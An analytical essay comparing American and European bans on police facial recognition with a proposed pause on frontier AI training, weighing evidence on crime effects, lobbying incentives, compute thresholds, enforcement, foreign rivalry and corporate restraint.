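Taliaferro compared the eight Massachusetts cities and towns that had banned police facial recognition with others in the state, 293 in all, using crime reports from 2017 to 2023. After a ban, vandalism and other property damage rose by an estimated 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 residents (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 9.2). He found no significant change in any other type of crime.

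Even the rise in vandalism may be chance. It is significant only at the 10% level, at which a test gives a false alarm one time in ten when there is no real effect. Taliaferro tested eleven types of crime, and if the bans had no effect, eleven independent tests at that level would still give at least one false alarm about 69% of the time. He also compared crime in 14 cities around the country in the 30 days before and after their bans. Robberies rose, but vandalism and serious assaults fell, which looks more like chance than the effect of a ban.

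The thesis doesn't show that the bans were harmless, either. Four of the eight places had no reported use of facial recognition before their bans, so including them would hide any harm that occurred only in the other four. The estimates are also very imprecise. For property crime as a whole, the interval runs from a fall of 12 incidents a month per 100,000 residents to a rise of 16. Taliaferro himself thinks the lack of significant results is most likely due to a lack of data.

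Kim and Joo found in a 2025 conference paper that the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans, and by a similar amount across racial and gender groups. This is the most direct evidence that bans leave crimes unsolved. But most of the bans came during the pandemic and the protests of 2020, which themselves disrupted policing, perhaps more in the cities that were passing bans.

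The size of any real effect depends on how often police would have used the software. Suppose a city records 10,000 crimes a year and solves 2,000 of them, including 20 that it could not have solved without a facial recognition match. A ban would lower its clearance rate from 20% to 19.8%. A comparison of a few dozen cities could hardly detect a change that small, and 20 arrests a year is far more than New Orleans's official searches produced. If clearance rates fall by much more than this after a ban, either police were using the software more than their records show or something else was responsible.

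### Wrongful arrests and unsolved cases

Bans also save money when they prevent wrongful arrests. Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, the man arrested over the stolen watches. It also covered his legal costs and promised to change its procedures. His was one of three misidentifications that led to lawsuits against the city, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. When Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission discussed borrowed searches in February 2026, Commissioner Krissie Fung cited the Detroit settlement as a warning of what the technology could cost taxpayers, Jannene reports.

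Taliaferro compares such a settlement with the extra vandalism he found after bans, which he estimates at about 51 incidents a year per 100,000 residents. He values each at no more than $2,661, the FBI's 2019 figure for a burglary, so the total is at most about $135,000 a year. He argues that the costs of using facial recognition would roughly cancel the savings if a city had a one in three chance each year of a wrongful arrest that cost it $300,000 plus legal fees.

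One in three is far too high for most cities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. There are probably others that nobody has traced to the software, but a typical city would still go many years without a settlement. The financial case for a ban is therefore weak.

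People who are wrongly arrested bear most of the harm. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a woman who was not pregnant. A man in Georgia spent a week in jail after a sheriff's office near New Orleans wrongly identified him as a purse thief. A settlement can compensate people like them, but it doesn't measure what a city gains by never arresting them or by not tracking everyone else.

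Police reply that bans have victims too, though these are harder to identify. After Milwaukee's chief gave up facial recognition, the police union said he had taken away a "critical" tool that helps detectives solve violent crimes. Its statement, published in FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*, said that removing such tools risks shifting danger onto residents and officers. The union gave no figures, and the department's records of its searches go back only to 2024. Detectives can describe cases that the software helped to solve, but nobody knows which unsolved cases it would have helped to solve without a ban.

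The legal scholar Jane Bambauer argues that critics of facial recognition forget to ask "Compared to what?" Police who can't use it will still look for suspects, by methods that also invade privacy and lead to mistakes. She adds that an officer who is confident of finding a suspect again later may be less likely to use force now. Her question applies to both sides, because how much harm a ban does depends on whether the older methods find the culprit anyway or lead to more arrests of innocent people. None of these studies measures which happens more often.

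On the available evidence, the sceptics are mostly right that cities lost little by banning facial recognition. Some cities gave up a tool their officers used, but only Kim and Joo found a clear loss after the bans, and their result may have other causes. Milwaukee's decision is the best counterexample, because its police were using the software and thought it valuable. Adoption, however, depends on the losses politicians expect. New Orleans's reversal showed that a ban can fail once people believe they are losing a lot by it, even if they are not.

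### Lobbying and the money at stake

Companies did not fight the early bans very hard. Portland's ban threatened them most because it also covered private use. The Markup reports that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The council passed the ban anyway and exempted private businesses only where they needed facial recognition to comply with other laws.

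That $12,000 is only Amazon's spending in one city, so it understates the total opposition. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that developers had increased their lobbying by May 2022, when New Orleans, Virginia and California were all reconsidering their restrictions. Still, the small sum suggests Amazon thought that it had little to lose or that lobbying would not help much. Spending $12,000 to make the ban one percentage point less likely would have been worthwhile only if the ban would have cost Amazon more than $1.2 million.

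Frontier developers have far more to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cost one developer $10 billion. Lobbying that made the pause one percentage point less likely would be worth up to $100 million to it, more than 8,000 times what Amazon spent in Portland. Other developers, chip makers and investors would make the same calculation.

A pause would cost developers mainly the sales that stronger models would have brought in and the money spent on hardware that nobody would have ordered just to run existing models. The total is hard to estimate. Revenue is a poor guide, because customers could keep paying for existing products during a pause like the one proposed in 2023. Developers would also keep some of the value of their data centres, since the same computers can run those products.

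A six-month pause might therefore cost much less than the industry's size suggests. A prohibition on superintelligence would cost much more, because many investors bought shares in these companies hoping they would build it. No accounts can show how much those investors would lose, because that depends on how profitable they expect superintelligence to be.

Opposition may be weaker than these sums imply, because some of the companies' leaders also fear the technology. Amodei and others signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing a letter costs a company almost nothing, and its executives could still lobby against a particular pause that threatened its income.

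### When a large loss is acceptable

Supporters of a pause can accept all of this and reply that the size of the cost does not settle the matter. People pay large sums to avoid larger harms, and Germany gave up nuclear power stations that were still producing electricity. What matters is whether the pause prevents more expected harm than it causes. Let *C* be the cost of a pause, *L* the loss from an AI catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which the pause would reduce the probability of that catastrophe. The pause is worth its cost if

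*d* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *d* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If a pause cost $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, both invented figures, the pause would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would put *L* far higher and could justify the pause with a much smaller *d*.

The councils that banned facial recognition never had to agree on numbers like these. When *C* is close to zero, almost any danger is enough to justify a ban, so a supervisor who feared mass surveillance could vote with one who merely thought the software was inaccurate. We can infer little from San Francisco's 8 to 1 vote about how many of the eight would have supported a ban that required a large sacrifice. As a measure requires more sacrifice, supporters who see only a small danger drop out, and a frontier pause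 would keep only those who believe the risk is serious.

They would also have to believe that the pause would reduce the risk. A legislator may fear an AI catastrophe but think *d* is close to zero, because a foreign company would build the same system a little later. If a tenth of a legislature thinks a pause would prevent human extinction and the rest think the danger is imaginary, the pause fails, however much harm the tenth expects. A pause meant to last for decades would need a majority to keep believing in the danger through years in which, if the pause worked, no catastrophe happened.

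Even a majority may lose to a few companies, because each company has more reason to fight. Suppose a pause would cost five developers $2 billion each and bring a country's 330 million people an average expected benefit of $100 each. The total benefit, $33 billion, is more than three times the total cost. But each developer could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists and election campaigns, while few citizens would give up even a day's work for $100. In the fights over facial recognition, supporters of the bans were often more motivated than their opponents. Civil liberties groups campaigned for years, while the companies risked few sales in any one city and the San Francisco police had no working system to defend.

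A pause would hurt not only the developers but also people who own their shares, build their data centres or hope for new medicines, and these people have far more votes. A government could weaken the developers' opposition by compensating them, but taxpayers would then bear the cost and have their own reason to ask how likely the catastrophe is.

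## Banning one use compared with halting development

Cities gave up little by passing the bans, partly because the bans were narrow. They stopped certain people from using facial recognition in certain circumstances, but they didn't stop any company from improving it. A frontier pause would have to stop companies from developing more capable AI.

### What the American bans cover

San Francisco's ban applies only to "City Departments", which the city's Administrative Code defines as any city official, department, board, commission or other city body. Residents and businesses can still use facial recognition, and the city has no power over federal agencies. The ban also exempts federally regulated facilities at the city's airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff are exempt when they investigate or prosecute crimes if they first certify in writing that they need a particular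 technology. The certificate is a public record.

The ban is much stricter on those it does bind. It covers any process, even a partly automated one, that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by face. That includes unlocking a phone, which is why the supervisors had to change the law within months. Their amendment, *Administrative Code* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), passed 11 to 0 that December. A department may now own a device with built-in facial recognition if it needs the device for something else, can't delete the feature and doesn't use it. Before buying such a device, it must state in writing that the product is unavailable without the feature.

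The supervisors also narrowed the central sentence. The original version, quoted by the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that wants to limit federal power, banned "any Face Recognition Technology" and any information obtained from it. The current version adds the words "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this could allow officers to ask another agency to run a search on its own software. The police department does not read it that way, and the code has a separate exception for matches that a department receives unintentionally, did not request, and logs in its surveillance report. That exception would have little purpose if officers could freely request matches from other agencies.

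Madison's council voted 17 to 2 in December 2020 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition, but made exceptions for particular purposes. The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) calls the debate divisive. The police may still use the software to find missing children and victims of human trafficking or child sexual exploitation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that this preserved the department's existing use. The Tenth Amendment Center (2020) lists a further exception for identifying the user of a device. Government Technology reports that Rebecca Kemble, who co-sponsored the ordinance, called the technology "unreliable and faulty" and described the ban as more of a moratorium.

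Portland went further than either city. One ordinance bans use by city bureaus, with exceptions such as blurring faces in recordings before the city releases them, according to Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology*. On 9 September 2020 the council also voted unanimously to ban private use in stores, restaurants, hotels and other places that serve the public, according to the law firm Hunton (2020). *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition* (2021), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this as the first American law to prohibit certain uses by private businesses.

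The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* lets anyone injured by a material violation sue for their losses or for $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. People can still unlock their own devices with their faces, and social media apps can still detect faces in pictures. The ban does not apply to homes, private clubs or other places closed to the public, so a Portland company can develop facial recognition in its own offices and sell it to a shop in Seattle.

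### The European moratorium and the AI Act

In January 2020 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, briefly considered a broader rule than any of these. A leaked draft of a policy paper, quoted in infolaw's *Divergence from EU*, would have banned public and private bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces "for a definite period (eg three to five years)". The Commission wanted the time to work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* reports that a new draft of 21 January omitted the ban. The Commission instead let member states decide whether to ban the technology, according to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*.

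While the EU was still considering the moratorium, the AI researcher Andrew Ng criticised it in *The Problem With the EU’s Moratorium on Face Recognition* (2020). He shared the worry about misuse but called a long moratorium "a terrible idea". Five years is "an eternity in AI", he wrote, and European teams would fall behind those in the United States and China. He argued that hard problems in facial recognition were still unsolved, such as following a person from one camera to the next or recognising someone who leaves the frame and comes back, and that Europe might end up licensing the solutions from American and Chinese companies.

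Ng treated a ban on use as a ban on development. European companies could still have built the software and sold it abroad, and the draft made exceptions for research and security projects, as MIT Technology Review reported. But he was partly right, because it is hard to improve tracking across many cameras without trying it in busy places. The draft did not specify which research projects it would exempt, so nobody could tell how much of that work would have continued.

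The EU did eventually pass a ban, though a much narrower one. In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance. Negotiators agreed that December on a text with exceptions for the police, as Biometric Update reports. The result is Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits live facial recognition, and other live identification from a distance, when police use it in places open to the public. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the three exceptions, each of which allows the technology only where it is strictly necessary:

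- to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must pass a law permitting any of these exceptions before its police can use it. The police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

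The safeguards are demanding, but they apply to a small part of what police do with the technology. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act's ban covers live identification but not searches on recordings. European police could run a search like the one in Jacksonville without violating the ban. The ban also doesn't cover a shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf, although other rules do. San Francisco's ban covers both live use and searches on stored images, but it applies only to that city's staff.

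The AI Act's prohibition also does not restrict developers. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out that this ban applies only to use, while most of the others in Article 5 forbid companies to put a system on the market. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) gives the same interpretation. A European company may therefore build a live identification system and sell it to a police force that isn't allowed to use it in the street.

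Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this prohibition. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026. They come closer to regulating development because a company may not sell a system whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the system has adequate safeguards.

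These two bans show that a legislature can regulate what a system can do as well as who uses it. But the legislators knew which output they wanted to prevent. They also regulated only sale, deployment and use, so a company does not break either ban by training such a model and keeping it in a laboratory.

### Facial recognition improved during the bans

Companies were still developing facial analysis systems on the day San Francisco voted on its ban (Fortune, 2019). In 2014, the best program tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches of a mugshot database. By 2018, the year before the first ban, the failure rate was about 0.2%. The National Academies reported that 99.9% of searches succeeded in 2023, which implies a failure rate of about 0.1%. The tests changed over the years, so the figures are only roughly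 comparable, but they give no sign that progress stopped.

Developers also adapted quickly to face masks in 2020, the year Boston, Portland and Madison passed their bans. In July NIST reported that even the best of 89 programs made errors between 5% and 50% of the time when one of the two photographs being compared had a digitally added mask. By December developers had submitted 65 more programs, some of them much more accurate on masked faces.

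The bans may have slowed the software's improvement by keeping those cities from becoming customers, but the effect was probably tiny, since police forces elsewhere, airports and phone makers could still buy it. The bans removed one use by one type of buyer, or a few uses in Portland's case, and were never meant to hold back the technology.

### What triggers each rule

Every rule of this kind needs a trigger, a fact that makes a permitted act forbidden. For a use ban, the trigger is a named use by a named user.

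| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City departments | Obtaining, keeping or using facial recognition or its results | Private and federal use, development, sale |
| Madison | City agencies | Use for a purpose that is not on the list of exceptions | Private and federal use, searches for missing children and trafficking victims, development, sale |
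| Portland | City bureaus and private parties | Use by a bureau, or private use in a place that serves the public | Private use elsewhere, federal use, development, sale |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) | Police and those acting for them | Live identification in a public place without an authorised exception | Searches on recordings, development, sale |
| Frontier pause | AI developers | A training run above a set amount of computation | Smaller training runs, use and sale of existing models |

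A frontier pause can't be triggered by a particular use, as the bans are, because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model before it exists. Developers train it on a huge range of data and find out much of what it can do by testing it afterwards, so a pause has to stop the training run before anyone knows whether the model would have been dangerous. Madison could exempt searches for missing children because an officer knows the purpose of a search before starting it. A legislature could not sensibly exempt training runs meant for medical research, since a model good enough to design experiments might also be good at breaking into computers.

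The usual substitute is computation, which a developer can estimate in advance. If a model has *N* adjustable parameters and trains on *D* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the number of arithmetic operations is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ operations. A pause could forbid any training run that uses more than a set number of operations.

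Two laws already use training-compute thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and a 2025 California law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws require developers above the threshold to take precautions or disclose information, but neither forbids the training. The EU is also building the means to enforce its rules. Since July 2026 its AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand information from them and evaluate their models, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial guide to the Act's amendment.

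Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. A computation threshold would block large training runs that would have produced harmless models and permit small ones that produce dangerous models. San Francisco's supervisors did not face this problem, because they objected to a specific thing police might do and could ban it by name. The city bans therefore provide no evidence that a legislature can choose a sensible threshold or defend it against companies that say their own runs are safe.

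### Why a pause might be easier to police

Supporters of a pause can reasonably respond that a development ban may involve far fewer places to monitor than a use ban, even though it covers a much larger activity. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and an officer in any of them can email another agency to ask for a search.

A frontier training run, by contrast, takes a great deal of hardware. The number of chips it needs is

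*n* = *C* ÷ (*s* × *u* × *t*),

where *s* is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of the Nvidia H100 of 2022, and suppose it achieves 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days then needs about 32,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, they would draw tens of megawatts of electricity, as much as a town. A developer could stretch the run over a year and manage with 8,000 chips, but its rivals would have more time to overtake it and inspectors would have more time to find it.

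The chip supply chain also has very few companies in it, as PauseAI argues. Governments could use manufacturers' sales records to trace large orders to the buildings where the chips are installed. They could require reports from cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and check electricity use. A large training run also needs many engineers, any of whom might report it. Police bans have no equivalent of the chip factory, where a regulator could stop thousands of violations at once, early in the process.

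This argument has merit, but a government that can find a violation may not be willing to punish it. It would still have to send in inspectors and shut down a training run worth billions of dollars, and the chip supply chain does not make that decision easier.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A data centre full of AI chips would be legal during a pause, because companies could keep selling access to existing models. A regulator could count chips to find out which buildings could house a forbidden training run, but would need records from inside a building to tell whether one was under way.

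### Falling thresholds

The argument from concentration assumes that dangerous training will keep needing enormous amounts of hardware. Developers, however, learn to get the same results from less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every *h* months, a threshold that starts at *T*₀ must fall to

*T*(*m*) = *T*₀ × 2^(−*m*/*h*)

after *m* months to keep forbidding models of the same ability. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that *h* had been about eight months for language models. At that rate a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall by about 40% during a six-month pause, and the smallest forbidden 90-day run would need about 19,000 chips instead of 32,000. Inspectors could still find that.

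Over ten years, the same formula gives 15 halvings, a more than 30,000-fold reduction that would bring the 32,000 chips down to about one. If that happened, enforcing a ban on superintelligence would mean checking what people did with ordinary office equipment.

The ten-year figure is not a reliable forecast. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce past gains in experiments and found that many depend on scale. Most came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows as models get larger. Progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If developers need large models to benefit from new methods, someone hiding a small run would gain less from them. A pause would also stop the large experiments that test such methods. But it would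 not stop theoretical work or small experiments, and existing AI systems could help with both, so the threshold would probably still have to fall, though more slowly.

### Training that happens later

A second difficulty is that reinforcement learning after the initial training can make an existing model much more capable without a new training run of the kind covered by the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The model attempts many problems, such as math or programming tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

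Further training can also be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had spent about $294,000 on computation to turn an existing model into R1, which solves problems by reasoning through them at length. It used 512 chips, compared with 32,000 in the example above. DeepSeek had already spent millions of dollars on the original model, so building such a system from nothing would cost much more. But a pause that counted only initial training would miss this second step, and companies have published many capable models that anyone can download and train further.

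Newer models no longer always take more computation to train than older ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI appears to have put more of its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. A rule that banned only training runs larger than GPT-4.5's would have allowed GPT-5, even though it is more capable.

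Legislators can close part of this gap by adding up the computation used in every stage of training. California's 2025 law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A pause could use the same method, but it would need a rule for models already above the threshold. Forbidding all further training of those models would prevent companies even from correcting dangerous behaviour. If the rule instead allowed each company a small amount of training, developers would try to get the most improvement from it.

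Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise from outside than initial training. Much of its computation goes into generating answers, just as it does when a data centre serves customers, so an inspector would have to check whether the company was using the answers to update the model. Developers can also spread the work over several sites, because the machines that generate answers don't all have to be next to the ones that update the model.

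These problems matter much less to a six-month pause than to a long one. The companies able to train the largest models are known, the threshold would not have to fall far, and a developer that secretly improved an old model would gain at most a few months. A ban meant to last for decades would begin with the same few firms and data centres, but each gain in efficiency, and each published model that somebody could train further, would add to the places inspectors had to watch. If this continued long enough, inspectors would have to monitor thousands of possible violators who used ordinary equipment and left very little evidence, as San Francisco's auditors tried and failed to do.

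## Whether the bans faced competitors

Inspectors can stop only the developers that a pause covers. A rival outside the pause can openly train a larger model and overtake those that stopped. Sceptics say the city bans avoided this problem because no city was racing a foreign power to adopt facial recognition. Chinese and American companies were competing to sell the software around the world, but the councils that passed the bans had almost nothing to lose in that competition.

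### China as a warning and as a rival

Supporters of the bans mostly mentioned China as an example to avoid, as Matt Cagle of the ACLU did on the day San Francisco voted. In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, asked Congress to halt the Department of Homeland Security's use of face surveillance. EPIC (2020) described China as both the leading government in this technology and its leading exporter. It cited the tracking of Uighurs, a face scan required to register a new phone number, and a university testing the software to see whether students paid attention in lectures. EPIC thought American airports, schools and shops were pushing the United States in the same direction.

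Daniel Castro, who opposed the San Francisco ban, dismissed the comparison with China because Americans have strong constitutional protections. He said the city was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China", since a ban would leave it with outdated technology (quoted by his think tank, ITIF, 2019). Outdated technology would hurt San Francisco whatever the Chinese police did. In testimony to Congress eight months later, Castro (2020) again argued against bans, but he mentioned China mainly to support federal research funding. He said China was starting to outperform the United States on some measures of AI, and that several Chinese algorithms were better than American ones at recognising East Asian faces.

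Industry groups made the argument about foreign rivals more directly. The Security Industry Association's *Face Facts* (2020) warned that bans would cede the market to countries such as China and Russia, but listed this after three objections about safety and lost uses. In June 2020 the International Biometrics + Identity Association objected to a draft bill that would have suspended new uses by federal agencies. It said American companies could lose business and the country could lose its global leadership, according to Biometric Update's *IBIA says draft bill to block new U.S. federal use of facial*. Andrew Ng had made a similar prediction about Europe when the European Commission was considering its moratorium.

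In these examples, opponents worried most about foreign rivals when the proposed rule covered a whole country or continent. This makes sense because a national government's purchases might affect an industry, while one city's hardly do. A frontier pause would need at least a national law or an agreement among the main developers, so it would face the objection about foreign rivals from the start.

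Officials in Washington saw Chinese facial recognition as a threat. The South China Morning Post obtained emails in which an official at NIST, the agency that tests the software, expected "foreign bad actors" with access to its tests to be a recurring concern. The government responded by acting against the Chinese companies. This did not require San Francisco's police to buy the technology. The Commerce Department sanctioned nine Chinese companies over the treatment of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities, as the Asia Society noted in September 2020.

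Xu Li, the head of SenseTime, one of China's largest facial recognition companies, responded to San Francisco's ban by urging cities to regulate the technology rather than restrict it, and said regulation was crucial to its wider adoption, according to Biometric Update's *Opinions roll in on whether to ban, regulate, or hardly regulate biometric*. He did not welcome the ban as a competitive advantage, and may have been more worried that the idea would spread to his own customers than hopeful of gaining from American companies losing a few of theirs.

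### Police contracts and exports in China

Economists' later research on how the Chinese industry grew shows what an American refusal could have changed. Facial recognition companies need a lot of video of faces from different angles, and Chinese police collect it with street cameras. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared companies that won police contracts in places with many high-resolution cameras to companies that won them in places with few. Both groups got money and political connections, so any difference between them probably came from the data. Over three years, the companies with more data produced about two more commercial programs each.

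Political unrest also increased demand. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after protests, and that conditions that tend to cause unrest then led to less of it where police already had more of the technology. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used the weather, which influences whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police buy. Two years after its first contract of this kind, a company was producing about ten more programs, a rise of 48.6%, and was three times as likely to start exporting. The number of programs doesn't measure their quality, though.

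In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these deals and the United States 215. The researchers wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that China exported to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

China's lead over the United States in deals was small, and the count gives a sale to one building the same weight as a sale to a whole police force. The two countries differed more in whom they sold to. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, while American exports showed no such bias.

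American companies did have foreign competitors, so the sceptics' claim that there was no race is too broad. But China's advantage came from its own police and from foreign governments that wanted to control protests. San Francisco's supervisors could not have matched that advantage by letting their police search mugshots. A national ban in the United States might have hurt American companies more, because it would have removed many customers and perhaps some data. Even then, the companies would have borne most of the loss, while the councils that voted for bans answered to residents.

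American voters who hear that China is ahead in facial recognition may decide that the United States should not follow, but their natural reaction to hearing that China is ahead in frontier AI is to want the United States to catch up.

### How a rival changes the choice

Two small tables with invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a council values facial recognition's help to the police at 2 and its harm to residents' privacy at 5. Using it is then worth −3 to the city, and refusing it is worth 0. If Beijing's police use it and the city refuses, a local company might lose a few sales to a Chinese one, which would make refusing worth −0.1.

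| | Beijing's police hold back | Beijing's police use it |
|---|---|---|
| **City refuses** | 0 | −0.1 |
| **City uses it** | −3 | −3 |

Refusing is better for the city by 3 if Beijing holds back and by 2.9 if it doesn't. A council that put the benefit at 5 and the harm at 2 would want the software in both cases. Either council can decide without knowing what Beijing will do.

Suppose a country and its rival are each deciding whether to pause frontier AI. If both pause, the country gains 4 because the world is safer. If both continue, it loses 2 because of the danger. If it continues alone, it gains a large lead, worth 6 after allowing for the danger. If it pauses alone, it loses 10.

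| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 4 | −10 |
| **Country continues** | 6 | −2 |

Pausing leaves this country worse off than continuing would, by 2 if the rival also pauses and by 8 if the rival continues. The rival also does better by continuing whatever this country does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A developer deciding whether to stop has the same problem on a smaller scale, but it risks losing customers and researchers rather than national power.

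Grace's game allowed the danger of AI itself to remove the temptation to race. Verification can remove it even if the danger is lower. Suppose the two countries agree to pause, and each has a probability *p* of catching the other cheating before the cheater gets ahead. If that happens, both resume and end up with −2. A country that cheats on an honest partner can then expect

6 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p* = 6 − 8*p*,

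and the honest partner can expect −10 + 8*p*. If *p* is 90%, cheating brings −1.2 instead of 6, and being cheated costs 2.8 instead of 10.

| | Rival keeps the pause | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps the pause** | 4 | −2.8 |
| **Country cheats** | −1.2 | −2 |

With verification, the country does best by keeping the pause if its rival does, and slightly better by cheating if its rival cheats. Keeping the pause is the better choice if the country thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that the rival will keep it. Without verification, the country would do better by cheating even if it were certain that the rival would keep the pause, because its payoff would be 6 instead of 4.

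With these numbers, cheating on an honest partner is worse than complying once *p* is above 25%. That threshold rises with the value of a sole lead. If a sole lead were worth 60 instead of 6, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 90% of the time. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner control of the world should therefore demand much better inspections than someone who expects it to be a good product.

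### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

The companies that sold facial recognition in the United States had domestic competitors, and three of the largest held back anyway. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, 2020).

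Two days later Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for one year, with exceptions for organisations that look for missing or trafficked children. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Microsoft had already promised in 2019 not to sell it for mass surveillance anywhere in the world, according to Biometric Update's *AI policy advisor says facial recognition bans could spread to states*.

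Amazon and Microsoft restricted who could buy or use their facial recognition software, but they remained free to improve it for everyone else. Only IBM's promise fits the Asia Society's description of all three companies as pausing or ending development of the technology for police forces.

Still, the three companies acted within four days, without a treaty or a law, and none of them waited for proof that the others would stop. This is some evidence that rivals can follow one another in holding back a product when the public is watching. But they didn't have much business to lose. A person familiar with IBM's decision told CNBC that the product brought in little revenue. Police bought most of their software from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling it. A frontier developer that stopped improving its models would be holding back its main product.

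The promises have lasted, within narrow limits. In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium until further notice. When the Justice Department disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium. It said the moratorium covered police comparing faces in criminal investigations, and Rekognition had many other features. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

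IBM's promise had a larger gap. In 2023 The Verge reported that the company had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, with facial recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose software and that it still opposed mass surveillance. IBM had written the promise itself and could decide what it meant, and no court or inspector was responsible for correcting the company.

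Companies that hold back have a reason to want a law, because it would bind their competitors too. Microsoft tied its promise to such a law, and Washington State had recently passed facial recognition rules that some people criticised because a Microsoft employee had written them, Biometric Update reported. The critics had reason to be suspicious, since a company can ask for the rules that suit it best. But a leading company that wants to hold back and fears losing customers would also ask for a law.

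### Clearview AI

Large technology companies had held back one form of facial recognition for much longer. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built technology that could identify people from a photograph and had decided not to release it. He said he knew of no other technology that Google had built and then stopped. The reporter Kashmir Hill wrote in *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023) that Facebook engineers had built a device that could name the people in front of its wearer. Facebook did not release it either.

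Clearview AI then built its face search engine with a small team, relying on published research. After the New York Times exposed the company, Inside Story observed that such a product had long been technically possible, but technology companies had not been keen to make it, or at least to be seen making it. Their reluctance probably helped Clearview, because it could offer the police this service without competing with Google or Facebook, which were better equipped to provide it.

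Restraint by the leading companies delayed public face search by several years but did not prevent it. Legislators could have used that time to write rules, much as supporters of a short pause want time to write safety standards. But few legislators acted until a company had sold the technology to hundreds of police forces.

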